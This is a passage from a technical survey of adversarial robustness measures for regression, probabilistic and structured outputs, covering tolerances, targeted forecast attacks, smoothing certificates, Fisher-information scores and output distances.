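Dividing the tolerance by the slope cancels the output units and leaves a distance in input space, just as dividing the margin by the slope does for a classifier. A common alternative, dividing outputs by their standard deviation in the dataset, also removes the units but makes the metric depend on the dataset. The same model would look four times less sensitive on a dataset whose outputs are four times more spread out.

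### Fixing the tolerance or reporting the worst deviation

Einziger, Goldstein and colleagues (2019), in *Verifying Robustness of Gradient Boosted Models*, define robustness for regression with two limits. A model f is (ε, δ)-robust at x if

|f(x) − f(x′)| ≤ δ for every x′ with ‖x − x′‖ < ε

Here ε limits the input change and δ is the tolerance. Other papers use ε for the tolerance and δ for the perturbation, so the tolerance is τ from here on. The share of test inputs at which the model meets this condition replaces accuracy at a fixed perturbation size. For models made of decision trees, Einziger and colleagues can check the condition exactly. They write the trees as a logical formula, add the requirement that the output changes by more than τ, and give the result to a solver, which either finds an input that breaks the condition or proves that none exists.

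In *Adversarial Robustness Guarantees for Gaussian Processes*, Patanè, Blaas and colleagues (2021) use one definition of robustness for both regression and classification, setting the tolerance to zero for classification. This works because class labels can't change by a tiny amount.

The other option is to fix only the perturbation size r and report the worst deviation:

D(x, r) = max |f(x′) − f(x)| over all x′ within r of x

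A model is robust at tolerance τ exactly when D(x, r) ≤ τ, so this definition lets the reader choose the tolerance. That choice can reverse which of two models ranks as more robust. Suppose model A's output changes by 1 per unit of input, while model B's output is flat except for a single step of 0.6 at a distance of 0.1 from x. At a tolerance of 0.5, A withstands perturbations up to 0.5 and B only up to 0.1. At 0.8, A withstands perturbations up to 0.8 and B withstands perturbations of any size.

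Yu and colleagues use the corrupted-instance definition of the worst deviation, which compares the attacked prediction with the true value instead of the clean prediction. They tested a training method that limits how much information about the input a network keeps in its internal features. When the network estimated people's ages from photographs, its root mean square error (RMSE) was about 8.7 years without an attack, 10.8 under the fast gradient sign method and 12.1 under a stronger PGD attack. The training method had the lowest error of six methods under both attacks. But most of the 12.1-year error was present without an attack, so an error under attack is informative about robustness only when compared with the clean error.

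### When the attacker wants a particular number

Someone attacking a classifier wants either any wrong label or a specific one. When the output is a number, the attacker has more possible goals, and an attack can partially succeed. *Targeted Adversarial Attacks on Wind Power Forecasts* (Heinrich, Scholz and colleagues, 2023) distinguishes three goals. An untargeted attack makes the forecast as wrong as possible, a semi-targeted attack pushes it into a chosen range, and a targeted attack makes it follow a chosen curve. The last two can be more dangerous because an untargeted attack may produce a forecast so absurd that operators notice.

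They scored damage to the forecast and success for the attacker separately. Let ŷ be the clean forecast, ŷ′ the attacked forecast, y the true output and a the attacker's target. The two scores are

Performance score = min { 1, exp( 1 − RMSE(ŷ′, y) / RMSE(ŷ, y) ) }

Deformation score = min { 1, exp( 1 − RMSE(ŷ, a) / RMSE(ŷ′, a) ) }

The performance score falls as the attack increases the forecast's error, and the deformation score falls as the forecast gets closer to the target. Both equal 1 when the attack changes nothing. The total score is their harmonic mean, which is low if either score is low. Two scores are necessary because an attack can miss its target and still greatly increase the forecast's error. For example, when attackers tried to push one model's forecasts into the lowest quarter of the range, the deformation score was 0.59 but the performance score was 0.12.

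The experiment used two kinds of model, both forecasting eight hours ahead. An LSTM, a network for sequences, predicted the output of single wind farms from past power and a wind speed forecast. A convolutional network (CNN) predicted the output of all Germany from weather maps of 100 × 85 cells. The attacks used 100-step PGD and could change each wind speed by about 0.5 metres per second. The table gives errors as percentages of installed capacity, and each error range covers four attacker targets, which were either curves or output ranges.

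| | LSTM | LSTM, adversarially trained | CNN | CNN, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error without attack | 12.90 | 13.24 | 5.24 | 6.22 |
| Error under untargeted attack | 15.30 | 14.99 | 46.18 | 7.77 |
| Performance score, untargeted | 0.79 | 0.84 | 0.05 | 0.82 |
| Total score, semi-targeted | 0.78–0.84 | 0.82–0.88 | 0.01–0.10 | 0.46–0.67 |
| Total score, targeted | 0.86–0.90 | 0.90–0.93 | 0.00–0.01 | 0.69–0.79 |

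Attackers could make the CNN forecast almost anything, although without an attack it was more accurate than the LSTM, which had a different task. Heinrich and colleagues suspect that the cause is the size of the CNN's input, since a weather map gives an attacker thousands of values to change. In one example, an attacker had to make changes 20 times larger than the experiment's limit to force the LSTM to follow a target. The altered wind speeds often had the same shape as the false forecast, which suggests that the LSTM was responding to wind in a physically sensible way.

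These scores have no units and need no tolerance, but only because they divide by the model's own errors. If an attack raises one model's error from 2 to 4, the performance score is exp(−1) ≈ 0.37. If it raises another's from 10 to 12, the score is exp(−0.2) ≈ 0.82. The second model looks more robust, although its error grew by the same amount and its error under attack is three times as large. A model that always forecasts the same power, whatever its input, gets a perfect 1 on both scores.

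### Certificates: from the median to the mean

Ping-yeh Chiang and colleagues extended Cohen and colleagues' certificate to numbers in 2020 with median smoothing. They developed it for object detection, where the outputs include the coordinates of boxes around objects. Jiang, Guo and colleagues (2024), who use the method in *Certifiably Robust Image Watermark*, state its guarantee as follows. Run the model on many copies of x with Gaussian noise of standard deviation σ, and output the median. Under any L2 perturbation smaller than R, the new median lies between two percentiles of the original noisy outputs:

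lower limit: the Φ(−R/σ) percentile; upper limit: the Φ(R/σ) percentile

The proof uses the same limit as the classifier radius. If an event has probability p, moving the input by R lowers Φ⁻¹(p) by at most R/σ. Let q be the upper limit above. At x, the output is at most q with probability Φ(R/σ), so after the move this probability is at least Φ(0) = 0.5, and the median is still at most q. The lower limit follows in the same way.

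With σ = 0.5 and R = 0.25, for example, Φ(0.5) ≈ 0.69, so the median stays between the 31st and 69th percentiles. The tester doesn't have to choose a tolerance first, because the percentiles show how far the output could move. To get a radius for a given tolerance, the tester finds the largest R at which both percentiles are within τ of the median. (A list of many numbers has no single median, so center smoothing uses the centre of a ball instead.)

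Rekavandi and colleagues developed two other methods, RS-Reg and α-smoothing. *Higher-Order Certified Robustness for Regression* (Zhang and Frank, 2026) describes how both first define an acceptance region around a fixed value, then estimate the probability that a noisy output falls inside it. Each output is now either inside or outside the region, which suits the kind of proof used for classifiers. α-smoothing also discards the most extreme noisy outputs before averaging the rest, which makes the average more stable.

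Zhang and Frank object to the usual choice of fixed value, the base model's output on the clean input, because the model in use is the smoothed one. Suppose the base model outputs 10, the smoothed model outputs 10.8 and the tolerance is 1, so the acceptance region runs from 9 to 11. The smoothed output can then fall by 1.8, well over the tolerance, and still meet the guarantee, but it can rise by only 0.2. Centring the region on the smoothed output instead would invalidate the proof, because that output is a random estimate from the noisy runs.

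The fixed value can also be the true answer, in which case the certificate bounds the error directly. This is arguably what a tester wants most, but it can't be done once the model is in use, because the true answer is unknown. Median smoothing avoids this problem because its bounds describe the smoothed model's own output.

### Deriving a radius from the variance

Zhang and Frank smooth a base model f by taking its mean output under noise, g(z) = E[f(z + e)], where z is the input and e is Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ. Let C be the variance of the noisy outputs. Zhang and Frank use the calculus of variations to find the worst possible base model with this variance, but a shorter derivation gives the same formula.

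Let w be the ratio between the density of the noise centred at z + δ and that of the noise centred at z. Weighting each noisy output around z by w gives the average around z + δ, so g(z + δ) = E[w·f]. Because w has an average of 1,

g(z + δ) − g(z) = E[(w − 1)·(f − g(z))]

The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality limits the size of this average to the product of two standard deviations, √Var(w) · √C. For Gaussian noise, Var(w) = exp(‖δ‖²/σ²) − 1. Setting the product equal to the tolerance and solving for the perturbation size gives

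R = σ · √( ln(1 + τ²/C) )

The variance alone cannot guarantee a larger radius, because the inequality holds with equality for some base models. The units cancel, since converting metres to centimetres multiplies both τ² and C by 10,000.

With σ = 0.5, C = 4 and a tolerance τ of 1, the radius is 0.5 · √(ln 1.25) ≈ 0.236. Halving the tolerance to 0.5 reduces the radius to about 0.123. When τ is small compared with √C, this certificate is also approximately a tolerance divided by a slope, τ/(√C/σ), where the slope √C/σ is 4 in this example.

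The variance includes changes in every direction and of every shape, so it exaggerates what a single perturbation can do. Zhang and Frank therefore also estimate the gradient norm of the smoothed model, ‖G‖. The noisy outputs split into a linear part, with variance σ²‖G‖², and a remainder with the rest of the variance. The largest possible change for a perturbation of size R is then

R·‖G‖ + √(C − σ²‖G‖²) · √( exp(R²/σ²) − 1 − R²/σ² )

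The radius is the value of R at which the sum of the two terms equals the tolerance, and a simple numerical search finds it. If ‖G‖ = 2 in the example, the linear part accounts for a variance of 1 and leaves 3. At R ≈ 0.287, the two terms are about 0.57 and 0.43, which add up to the tolerance of 1.

| What is known (σ = 0.5, C = 4, tolerance 1) | Certified radius |
|---|---|
| Variance only | 0.236 |
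| Variance and a gradient norm of 0 | 0.398 |
| Variance and a gradient norm of 2 | 0.287 |
| Variance and a gradient norm of 4 | 0.250 |

A gradient norm of 4 is the highest that this variance allows, and only a linear model reaches it. The gradient-aware certificate is exact for that model, whose true radius is 0.25. Median smoothing also gives 0.25, because the model's noisy outputs are normally distributed with standard deviation 2. The variance-only radius is lower than all of these because it has to hold for the worst gradient norm, about 3.78.

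### How the certificates perform

Zhang and Frank's main test used a network that predicts how far a handwritten digit has been rotated. They certified 100 test digits with a tolerance of 10°. Their full method combines the mean, variance and gradient of the noisy outputs with the fact that angles lie between −180° and 180°. Each method used its best noise level. The last four columns give the share of digits with a prediction within 10° of the true angle and at least the stated certified radius.

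| Method | Mean radius | 0.10 | 0.15 | 0.20 | 0.25 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full method | 0.210 | 95% | 95% | 54% | 5% |
| Same, without the gradient | 0.090 | 57% | 2% | 1% | 1% |
| α-smoothing | 0.120 | 65% | 39% | 7% | 0% |

Adding the gradient more than doubled the mean radius. The full method gave a larger radius than α-smoothing for 94 of the 100 digits, including six for which α-smoothing certified nothing. The perturbations are still tiny. An L2 size of 0.21 is equivalent to changing one pixel by about a fifth of its brightness range.

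Certified accuracy also guarantees less here than it does for a classifier, whose certified predictions are correct and stay correct under attack. With a numerical output, the clean prediction may be off by 10° and a perturbation may move it another 10°, so the error under attack is only guaranteed to stay within 20°.

The second task was estimating age from photographs, with a tolerance of 6 years. The mean radius was 2.152, compared with 0.817 for α-smoothing, which certified nothing for 59 of 100 pictures. Both methods added noise with a standard deviation of 0.75 to pixel values between 0 and 1, enough to obscure much of a face. A model could get a large radius at that noise level by guessing similar ages for everyone, so the radius means little without the smoothed model's accuracy. The 95% in the table rules out this explanation for the digits.

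The comparison with α-smoothing is imperfect because the "success probability", which Zhang and Frank set to 0.9 for every method, means different things. For α-smoothing it is the probability that an output falls in the acceptance region, while for their own method it is the confidence in the statistical estimates. They did not compare their method with median smoothing in either experiment.

Their certificate also depends on estimates that lack a strict guarantee. Cohen and colleagues could bound a probability exactly from a finite number of votes. A variance is harder to bound because the sample may miss rare extreme outputs, so Zhang and Frank use confidence intervals that are exact only as the sample size grows without limit. When they attacked the smoothed digit model with PGD, they found a perturbation smaller than the certified radius for 2 of 100 digits, in one case only 0.39 times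 as large. They attribute this to sampling error and note that it is within the expected failure rate. For digits where the attack found a perturbation within its search limit, the perturbation was on average 3.4 times the certified radius, so most of the certificates were conservative.

### Smoothing without a certificate

Smoothing can also reduce errors under attack without providing a proven guarantee. In *Evaluating randomized smoothing as a defense against adversarial attacks in trajectory prediction*, Schumann, Figueiredo and colleagues (2026) tested smoothing on models that predict another vehicle's path from its recent movements. The attacker is that vehicle's driver, who drives slightly differently to mislead the prediction. Earlier attacks could alter a vehicle's past so much that it could no longer have reached its recorded future, so the recorded path was no longer the correct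 answer. Schumann and colleagues used attacks with limits designed to prevent this.

They tested two models, Trajectron++ and ADAPT, on two datasets: left turns in a driving simulator (L-GAP) and real traffic at German roundabouts (rounD). The smoothed prediction was the average of the model's predictions for 20 noisy copies of the vehicle's past motion. They added noise either to the positions or to the control inputs, such as acceleration, and on rounD they also tried training the models with noise. The table shows the average distance in metres between the predicted and actual positions. "Attack" means the strongest attack, with a limit of 1 metre, and "best" and "worst" are the smoothing settings with the lowest and highest error under that attack.

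| Model and dataset | No smoothing: clean | No smoothing: attack | Best smoothing: clean | Best smoothing: attack | Worst smoothing: attack |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trajectron++, L-GAP | 0.473 | 2.057 | 0.471 | 2.020 | 2.563 |
| ADAPT, L-GAP | 1.169 | 2.952 | 1.164 | 1.428 | 5.716 |
| Trajectron++, rounD | 0.116 | 6.335 | 0.498 | 0.930 | 10.088 |
| ADAPT, rounD | 0.537 | 0.747 | 0.494 | 0.569 | 3.565 |

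Under attack, the best smoothing setting always beat no smoothing, by 2% to 85%, but a bad setting could make the errors much worse. The best setting also differed between models and datasets, so a developer would have to find it by testing. Schumann and colleagues conclude that smoothing need not reduce accuracy on normal traffic, except for Trajectron++ on rounD, where the error without an attack more than quadrupled. Smoothing also helped most against attacks in that case.

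With heavy noise on the control inputs during training and use, ADAPT was stable but inaccurate on rounD. Its average error was 1.924 metres without an attack and 1.920 metres under the strongest one, more than twice the unsmoothed model's error under attack.

### Who can justify a tolerance?

A tolerance is easiest to justify when the number feeds into a decision. Jiang and colleagues smooth a program that checks an image for a watermark, a hidden string of bits that identifies it as AI-generated. The output is the share of bits that match, and the image counts as watermarked if this share reaches a threshold, which serves as the decision boundary. If the threshold is 0.80 and the smoothed share is 0.95, the share can rise by any amount without changing the decision, but the tolerance for a fall is 0.15, the distance to the threshold.

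A limit can also come from physics. Heinrich and colleagues chose their perturbation size, 0.5 metres per second, using the power curve of a common wind turbine, which relates output to wind speed. At the curve's steepest point, a change of that size alters the output by at most 10% of the turbine's maximum. This also suggests a tolerance. A forecast that followed the turbine's physics would change by no more than about 10 percentage points, while the attack raised the ordinary CNN's error by 41.

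Where neither a decision nor physics sets a limit, a tester may use the model's own average error as the tolerance, on the grounds that users already accept errors of that size. But a less accurate model then gets a larger tolerance and may therefore look more robust. The tolerances of 10° and 6 years in Zhang and Frank's experiments are adequate for comparing certificates on one model, since every method gets the same tolerance. The size of one method's advantage over another can still depend on the tolerance chosen. On one of their test functions, a smooth bowl, their method's mean radius was 56% larger than that of α-smoothing at a tolerance of 0.2 and only 8% larger at 0.5.

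One tolerance rarely suits the whole output range. An age estimate that is off by 6 years is a minor error for a 60-year-old but a serious one for a toddler. A turbine's power curve is steep at medium wind speeds and flat once the turbine reaches its maximum output, so a 10% tolerance that is reasonable on the steep part is far too loose on the flat part.

A relative tolerance, such as 10% of the output, works for ages and distances but not for quantities without a natural zero. For an output of 1 °C, a 10% tolerance is 0.1 °C. The same temperature in Fahrenheit is 33.8 °F, and 10% of that is 3.38 °F, or about 1.9 °C, so the tolerance again depends on the unit.

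The tolerance τ can vary between inputs, because certificates give a separate radius for each one. But the tester should avoid basing τ on the model's prediction. If a car is 50 metres away and the model predicts 100, a 10% tolerance becomes 10 metres instead of 5, so the mistake makes the model easier to certify.

Overestimates and underestimates may also need different limits. For example, overestimating the distance to the car ahead is more dangerous than underestimating it. Median smoothing allows for this because it gives separate lower and upper limits, whereas Zhang and Frank's formulas limit the size of the change in either direction.

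## Can a classifier's sensitivity score be rewritten for continuous and structured outputs?

If a model outputs only a number, its users have to decide how large a change matters, because the number alone doesn't show this. But many models output probabilities. A classifier gives one for each class, a language model gives one for each possible next word, and some regression models predict a bell curve instead of a single value. A metric that measures changes in these probabilities might therefore work for all of them. Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026) propose such a metric for classifiers in *Measuring Model Robustness via Fisher Information*. They leave other tasks for future work, which they write would require "reformulating F(x) for continuous or structured outputs", where F(x) is the matrix behind their metric.

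### KL divergence and the matrix F(x)

The metric's output distance is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. If a perturbation changes a classifier's probabilities from p to q, the divergence is

KL(p, q) = Σ pᵢ log(pᵢ / qᵢ)

The KL divergence KL(p‖q) is zero only when p and q are identical, and infinite if q gives zero probability to a class that is possible under p. It also depends on the order of p and q. If p is (0.9, 0.1) and q is (0.5, 0.5), the divergence is 0.37, and swapping them gives 0.51.

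For a small perturbation δ, the divergence grows with the square of the perturbation's size. It has no linear term because its minimum, zero, is at δ = 0. This gives the quadratic approximation

KL ≈ ½ δᵀF(x)δ, with F(x) = Σ pₖ gₖgₖᵀ

where gₖ is the gradient of log pₖ with respect to the input. F(x) is the Fisher information matrix of the input. Along any direction, it gives the average squared rate at which the log-probabilities change. Its largest eigenvalue, which is also its spectral norm ‖F‖, is that rate in the most sensitive direction. A perturbation of L2 size ε can therefore cause a divergence of about ½ε²‖F‖ at worst, and a low ‖F‖ should mean a robust model.

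F(x) can also be written in terms of the classifier's raw scores. If J is the Jacobian of the scores, then

F(x) = Jᵀ( diag(p) − ppᵀ )J

which is the covariance of the score gradients when the class is drawn at random from the predicted probabilities. Adding the same amount to every score leaves F unchanged, as it should.

F has one row and one column for each input value. Zhang and colleagues enlarged CIFAR-10 images to 224 × 224 pixels, so the full matrix would have about 22.7 billion entries. The metric is still practical to compute because, with ten classes, F is a sum of ten rank-one matrices, so a 10 × 10 matrix with entries √(pᵢpⱼ) gᵢ·gⱼ has the same largest eigenvalue.

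*The Adversarial Attack and Detection under the Fisher Information Metric* (2018) had already interpreted the matrix's eigenvalues as measures of robustness in particular directions, and *Defending Against Adversarial Attacks by Suppressing the Largest Eigenvalue* (2019) had used the largest eigenvalue in a defence. Zhang and colleagues turned the matrix into a score for comparing models. The score is the average over a set of images of either ‖F‖, where lower is better, or 1/‖F‖, where higher is better.

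### Results on CIFAR-10

The main comparison used 500 images and four networks trained to withstand the Carlini–Wagner attack. The last two columns show how often an attack succeeded.

| Network | Mean ‖F‖ | Mean 1/‖F‖ | Jacobian norm | Carlini–Wagner | PGD |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DenseNet121 | 2.18 | 5.16 | 0.47 | 54.55% | 94.81% |
| ResNet18 | 0.77 | 124.61 | 0.29 | 22.97% | 89.19% |
| ViT-B-16 (a vision transformer) | 0.61 | 77.36 | 0.25 | 39.39% | 96.97% |
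| VGG16 | 0.09 | 97,685.6 | 0.07 | 14.29% | 55.95% |

VGG16 is the most robust network in every column. This contradicts the paper's theory, which ranks the networks, from least to most robust, as DenseNet121, VGG16, ResNet18 and ViT-B-16. The theory multiplies upper bounds on the slopes of the layers and compares the architectures mainly by how many layers they have. Such a product can be far above a network's actual slope, and its size depends on the trained weights. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that weights and data can change the order, but still describe the theory as largely consistent with these results.

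In a second CIFAR-10 comparison in the same paper, VGG16 ranks last, with a mean 1/‖F‖ of 1.04. Differences in training may explain part of the change from 97,685.6, but averaging reciprocals also makes such large changes easy. If ‖F‖ were 0.09 for every image, the mean reciprocal would be about 11. If one image in 500 instead had a ‖F‖ of 0.00000002, which is quite possible when a classifier is nearly certain, its reciprocal would be 50 million and the mean would rise to about 100,000. Zhang and colleagues note such outliers for ResNet18 on MNIST, where the mean reciprocal was 24,510.91.

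The two averages also rank the networks differently, with ViT-B-16 ahead of ResNet18 on mean ‖F‖ but behind it on mean 1/‖F‖. Mean ‖F‖ gives the same order as the Jacobian norm, while mean 1/‖F‖ gives the same order as the Carlini–Wagner attack. Neither matches the order from PGD, which succeeded most often against ViT-B-16. Four networks have only 24 possible orders, so a perfect match with one attack is weak evidence.

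Avoiding attacks didn't save time either. For a ResNet18 on CIFAR-100, computing ‖F‖ took about three times as long as running PGD.

A second version of the score needs only the model's output probabilities, not its gradients. It shifts the input slightly in random directions and measures how the log-probabilities change. On CIFAR-100, it took about a quarter as long as the gradient version for ResNet18, but longer than the gradient version for ViT-B-16. For ResNet18, it gave 0.0056 on medical images and 0.0032 on CIFAR-100, while the gradient version gave 5.95 and 0.73. The estimates are hundreds of times too low because, in a space with many thousands of dimensions, a random direction is almost always nearly perpendicular to the most sensitive one. Zhang and colleagues count the two versions as agreeing because both score medical images higher, but the ratio between the datasets fell from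 about 8 to 1.75.

A later paper from an overlapping team allows a better test. *Structured Confidence Perturbation via Fisher Geometry for Adversarial Training* (Wei, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) compares ResNet-18 models trained in different ways and reports the median of ‖F‖, which outliers hardly affect. The table lists this median alongside accuracy under AutoAttack with an L2 limit of 0.5.

| Training method | Median ‖F‖ | Images with ‖F‖ of 0.01 or less | Accuracy under AutoAttack |
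|---|---|---|---|
| SCP | 0.0287 | 45.03% | 70.47% |
| SPP | 0.1131 | 32.61% | 70.15% |
| PIFGSM | 0.1332 | 33.10% | 64.22% |
| PGD | 0.1438 | 33.96% | 62.37% |
| MIFGSM | 0.2257 | 26.83% | 64.11% |
| TRADES | 0.3011 | 24.36% | 64.93% |

SCP and SPP, the team's own methods, have the best median ‖F‖ and the best accuracy. SCP perturbs its training images along the most sensitive direction of F, so its low ‖F‖ is unsurprising. Among the other four methods, ‖F‖ predicts accuracy poorly. TRADES has the highest median ‖F‖ of the four but also the highest accuracy, and in four of the six pairs, the model with the lower ‖F‖ is less accurate.

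Wei and colleagues also argue that DenseNet's many connections smooth its gradients and that attention makes a vision transformer's gradients noisy. The earlier paper, by contrast, rated DenseNet121 the least robust network and predicted that the transformer would be the most robust. Wei and colleagues' evidence is how much the gradient of the training loss varies between batches of images, not ‖F‖, so both results could be correct.

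### Checks on a two-class model

A model with one input x and two classes shows why ‖F‖ and robustness can differ. Suppose the class scores are kx and −kx, with k > 0. The model predicts the first class whenever x is positive, so at x = 1 the boundary is 1 away for every k. But F varies with k, since here it is the single number 4k²p(1 − p), where p is the probability of the first class.

| k | p at x = 1 | F at x = 1 | Distance to the boundary |
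|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.55 | 0.0099 | 1 |
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.42 | 1 |
| 5 | 0.99995 | 0.0045 | 1 |

Going from k = 1 to k = 5 makes F about 90 times smaller without moving the boundary. This happens because softmax flattens at high scores, which also distorted the probability gradient in the earlier linear example. The high confidence here comes only from multiplying the scores, whereas Zhang and colleagues interpret high confidence as a sign of a stable region. F is also low for the very hesitant model.

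The quadratic approximation also fails at k = 5. Moving the input from 1 to the boundary at 0 produces a divergence of 0.69, about 300 times the 0.0023 that F predicts. Zhang and colleagues measured the approximation error on real networks and found it small compared with ‖F‖, but they didn't compare it with the divergence, so their result doesn't show the relative error.

The same kind of model exposes an error in the paper's Theorem 3, which states that

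‖F‖ ≤ max pₖ(1 − pₖ) · ‖J‖²

For the scores x and −x at x = 0, both probabilities are 0.5 and the log-probabilities have slopes of 1 and −1, so F = 0.5 + 0.5 = 1. The squared norm of the Jacobian is 1² + 1² = 2, so the theorem in the main text gives an upper bound of 0.25 · 2 = 0.5, which is less than F. The paper's entry for the softmax function and the appendix version of the theorem both include a factor of 2 that the main text omits. With this factor, the bound is exactly 1. The omission doesn't affect the measured scores or the order of the architectures, but the main-text formula can give a limit that is half the true value.

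A more serious problem is an appendix formula that links ‖F‖ to randomized smoothing by giving the expected certified radius an upper limit of √(2π)·σ²·√‖F‖/4. If this formula were correct, models with a low ‖F‖ could only have small certified radii, the opposite of what the metric assumes. With k = 5 and σ = 0.5, the limit is about 0.011, but smoothing this classifier gives a radius of 1. The derivation is wrong because it compares one class's probability before and after a perturbation, whereas the smoothing formula compares the two leading classes under noise.

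### A number with a bell curve around it

The quadratic approximation doesn't depend on there being classes. *Inspecting adversarial examples using the Fisher information* (2019) gives it for probability distributions in general. So suppose a regression model outputs a Gaussian distribution with mean μ(x) and a fixed covariance matrix S, and let J now be the Jacobian of the mean. The gradient of the log-density at an outcome y is

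JᵀS⁻¹(y − μ)

To get F, multiply this by its own transpose and average over y. The average of (y − μ)(y − μ)ᵀ is S, which cancels one of the two inverses:

F(x) = JᵀS⁻¹ · S · S⁻¹J = JᵀS⁻¹J

The divergence between two Gaussians with the same covariance S is exactly ½ΔᵀS⁻¹Δ, where Δ is the shift in the mean, so the only remaining approximation is to treat the model as linear over the perturbation. F no longer depends on the predicted value, so the flattening at high scores disappears. Changing the output from metres to centimetres has no effect, since the variance changes by the same factor as the squared slope. The computational shortcut still works when the model has few outputs, but not when it outputs a whole image.

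However, the result now depends on a variance that someone has to supply. For a single output, F is (slope / standard deviation)², so a model with a slope of 2 has an F of 4 if the variance is 1 and 400 if the variance is 0.01. The input must move 1/√F to shift the output by one standard deviation, which is 0.5 in the first case and 0.05 in the second. This distance is again the tolerance divided by the slope, with the standard deviation as the tolerance.

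Ordinary training doesn't determine the variance, because minimizing squared error gives the same predictions as fitting a Gaussian with any fixed variance. Using the model's own average squared error as the variance would reward inaccuracy, just as using its average error as a tolerance does.

Some models predict their own variance v(x) for each input. With one input and one output, the formula is then

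F = μ′²/v + v′²/(2v²)

where the primes denote slopes. The second term registers changes in the model's stated uncertainty, which a metric based on the mean alone would miss. But the first term shrinks as v grows, so a model can lower its F by overstating its uncertainty. And, as with other sensitivity metrics, a model that ignores its input still gets the best possible score, here zero.

### A sequence of tokens

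A language model writes its answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary and converts the scores into probabilities with softmax. Each step is therefore a classification, and the original formula applies to it with only one change. Tokens are discrete, so the gradient must be taken with respect to the embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent the prompt's tokens inside the model.

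Liu, Zadeoğlu and colleagues (2026), in *Jacobian Scopes*, use this version to find which prompt tokens most influence the next one. The matrix for one step has a rank of at most the vocabulary size minus one, according to *Latent Semantic Manifolds in Large Language Models* (2026), but this limit saves little work when the vocabulary is large. Liu and colleagues keep only the direction in the model's final internal state that changes the next-token probabilities most. Keeping 256 directions improved their results only slightly. Keeping one takes a single backward pass, which took 0.027 seconds in one example, compared with 0.069 seconds for the forward pass. This partly addresses a limitation that Zhang and colleagues list for their metric, the computation needed for very large language models.

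Liu and colleagues tested the method by blanking out up to 20% of the tokens, starting with the most influential, and measuring how much the log-probability of the correct next token fell. For LLaMA-3.2 1B on LAMBADA, a test of guessing the last word of a passage, the combined fall was 1.32, compared with 0.26 when random tokens were blanked out. So for one output token, local sensitivity helps predict the effect of a much larger change to the input. But the test compares tokens within a prompt, so it doesn't show that a model with a lower F is more robust than one with a higher F.

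For a whole answer, the probability is the product of the probabilities at each step, so its logarithm is a sum. Let sₜ be the gradient of the log-probability of token t, given the prompt and the tokens before it. Then

F(x) = E[ (Σ sₜ)(Σ sₜ)ᵀ ] = Σ E[ Fₜ ]

where Fₜ = E[sₜsₜᵀ] for a given set of earlier tokens, and the outer average covers the beginnings that the model might generate. The products of gradients from different tokens drop out because, once the earlier tokens are known, the next token's gradient averages to zero. *Understanding LLM Parameter Update Sparsity through the Lens of Fisher* (2026) derives this result for changes to a model's parameters, and the same argument works for changes to its input. *Minimally Invasive Steering of Language Models* (2026) likewise averages one-step matrices over the beginnings that a model generates.

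The link between F and the KL divergence therefore still holds, but ‖F‖ is no longer comparable between answers of different lengths. Each additional token can increase ‖F‖ but never reduce it. If every token contributes 0.01 in the same direction, ‖F‖ is 0.1 for a 10-token answer and 5 for a 500-token answer, although the longer answer is no more fragile at any step. Dividing by the length solves this but hides isolated sensitive tokens. Suppose the only sensitive token in a 100-token answer is a "not" that contributes 5. The average is only 0.05, yet losing that token could reverse the answer's meaning.

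The low-rank shortcut also stops being usable, because it requires one gradient for each possible output, and a vocabulary of 50,000 allows about 10⁹⁴ answers of 20 tokens. A tester can instead sample answers from the model and average their matrices, but this gives an estimate, and the sample may miss unlikely answers with large gradients.

KL divergence also fails to account for meaning. Suppose a model gives "big" a probability of 0.9 and "large" 0.1, and a perturbation swaps the two probabilities. The divergence is 1.76, and it would be the same if the words were "legal" and "illegal", because the formula contains only the probabilities.

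One fix is to add up the probabilities of all answers with the same meaning before computing the divergence. "Big" and "large" then have a combined probability of 1 before and after the swap, so the divergence is zero. If the answers fall into a few groups, such as "yes", "no" and "unclear", the small-matrix shortcut works again. But someone has to decide which answers mean the same thing, and adding up the probabilities of every possible wording is impossible for long answers, so the tester must sample here too.

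Users often set a language model to always pick the most likely token. Dividing the model's token scores by a constant, called the temperature, then leaves the text unchanged but still changes the probabilities, and so also the score F. The same problem arises with k in the two-class model, where k equals one divided by the temperature.

### Generators without a density

The formulas so far use the logarithm of a probability or a probability density. Some image generators, such as generative adversarial networks, have neither. They pass random numbers through a fixed function, and the images they can produce typically form a thin surface within the space of all possible images.

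F does not exist for a generator that maps an input x to the point (x, z), where z is a random number between 0 and 1. The possible outputs lie on a vertical line segment, which has no area, so they have no density in the plane. If x moves from 0 to 0.001, the segment moves sideways by 0.001 and no longer overlaps with the old one, so the KL divergence is infinite. The divergence is zero when x stays the same and infinite for any change, whether 0.001 or 1,000, so it has no quadratic approximation from which to define F.

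The same happens with an ordinary regression model if its output is treated as certain, because all the probability is then on one value. The divergence can also be infinite when the output has a density. For example, if the outputs are spread evenly between x and x + 1, any increase in x makes some previously possible outputs impossible.

Adding Gaussian noise to the outputs makes the divergence finite. In the vertical-line example, noise of variance s gives F = 1/s, which is 100 for a variance of 0.01 and 10,000 for a variance of 0.0001. The size of F therefore depends on the noise variance the tester chooses, just as it depended on the chosen variance in regression.

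The alternative is to replace KL divergence with a measure of how far the outputs have moved. One such measure is an optimal transport distance, the smallest average distance needed to move one set of outputs onto the other. For the vertical line, this distance is 0.001, which matches the actual change, and computing it requires no density. None of the formulas for F still apply, but the tester can still look for the perturbation that changes the distribution of outputs most. This now requires a way to measure the distance between two individual outputs.

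## How should the difference between two sets, masks or images be measured?

For two numbers, the output distance is usually the size of their difference. Two boxes around a face, two outlines of a tumour or two reconstructed photographs can differ in many ways, and an output distance reduces these differences to one number. The choice of distance determines which differences count and whether a proof of robustness works.

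### Three rules, and common measures that break them

A distance d in the mathematical sense has three properties:

- Symmetry: d(a, b) = d(b, a).
- The triangle inequality: d(a, c) ≤ d(a, b) + d(b, c), so a detour through b is never shorter than the direct route.
- The distance is zero only when the two outputs are equal.

For sets, the Jaccard distance has all three properties. It is one minus the intersection over union (IoU), which is the area two sets share divided by the area they cover together. Identical boxes have a Jaccard distance of 0, and boxes that don't overlap have a distance of 1, however far apart they are.

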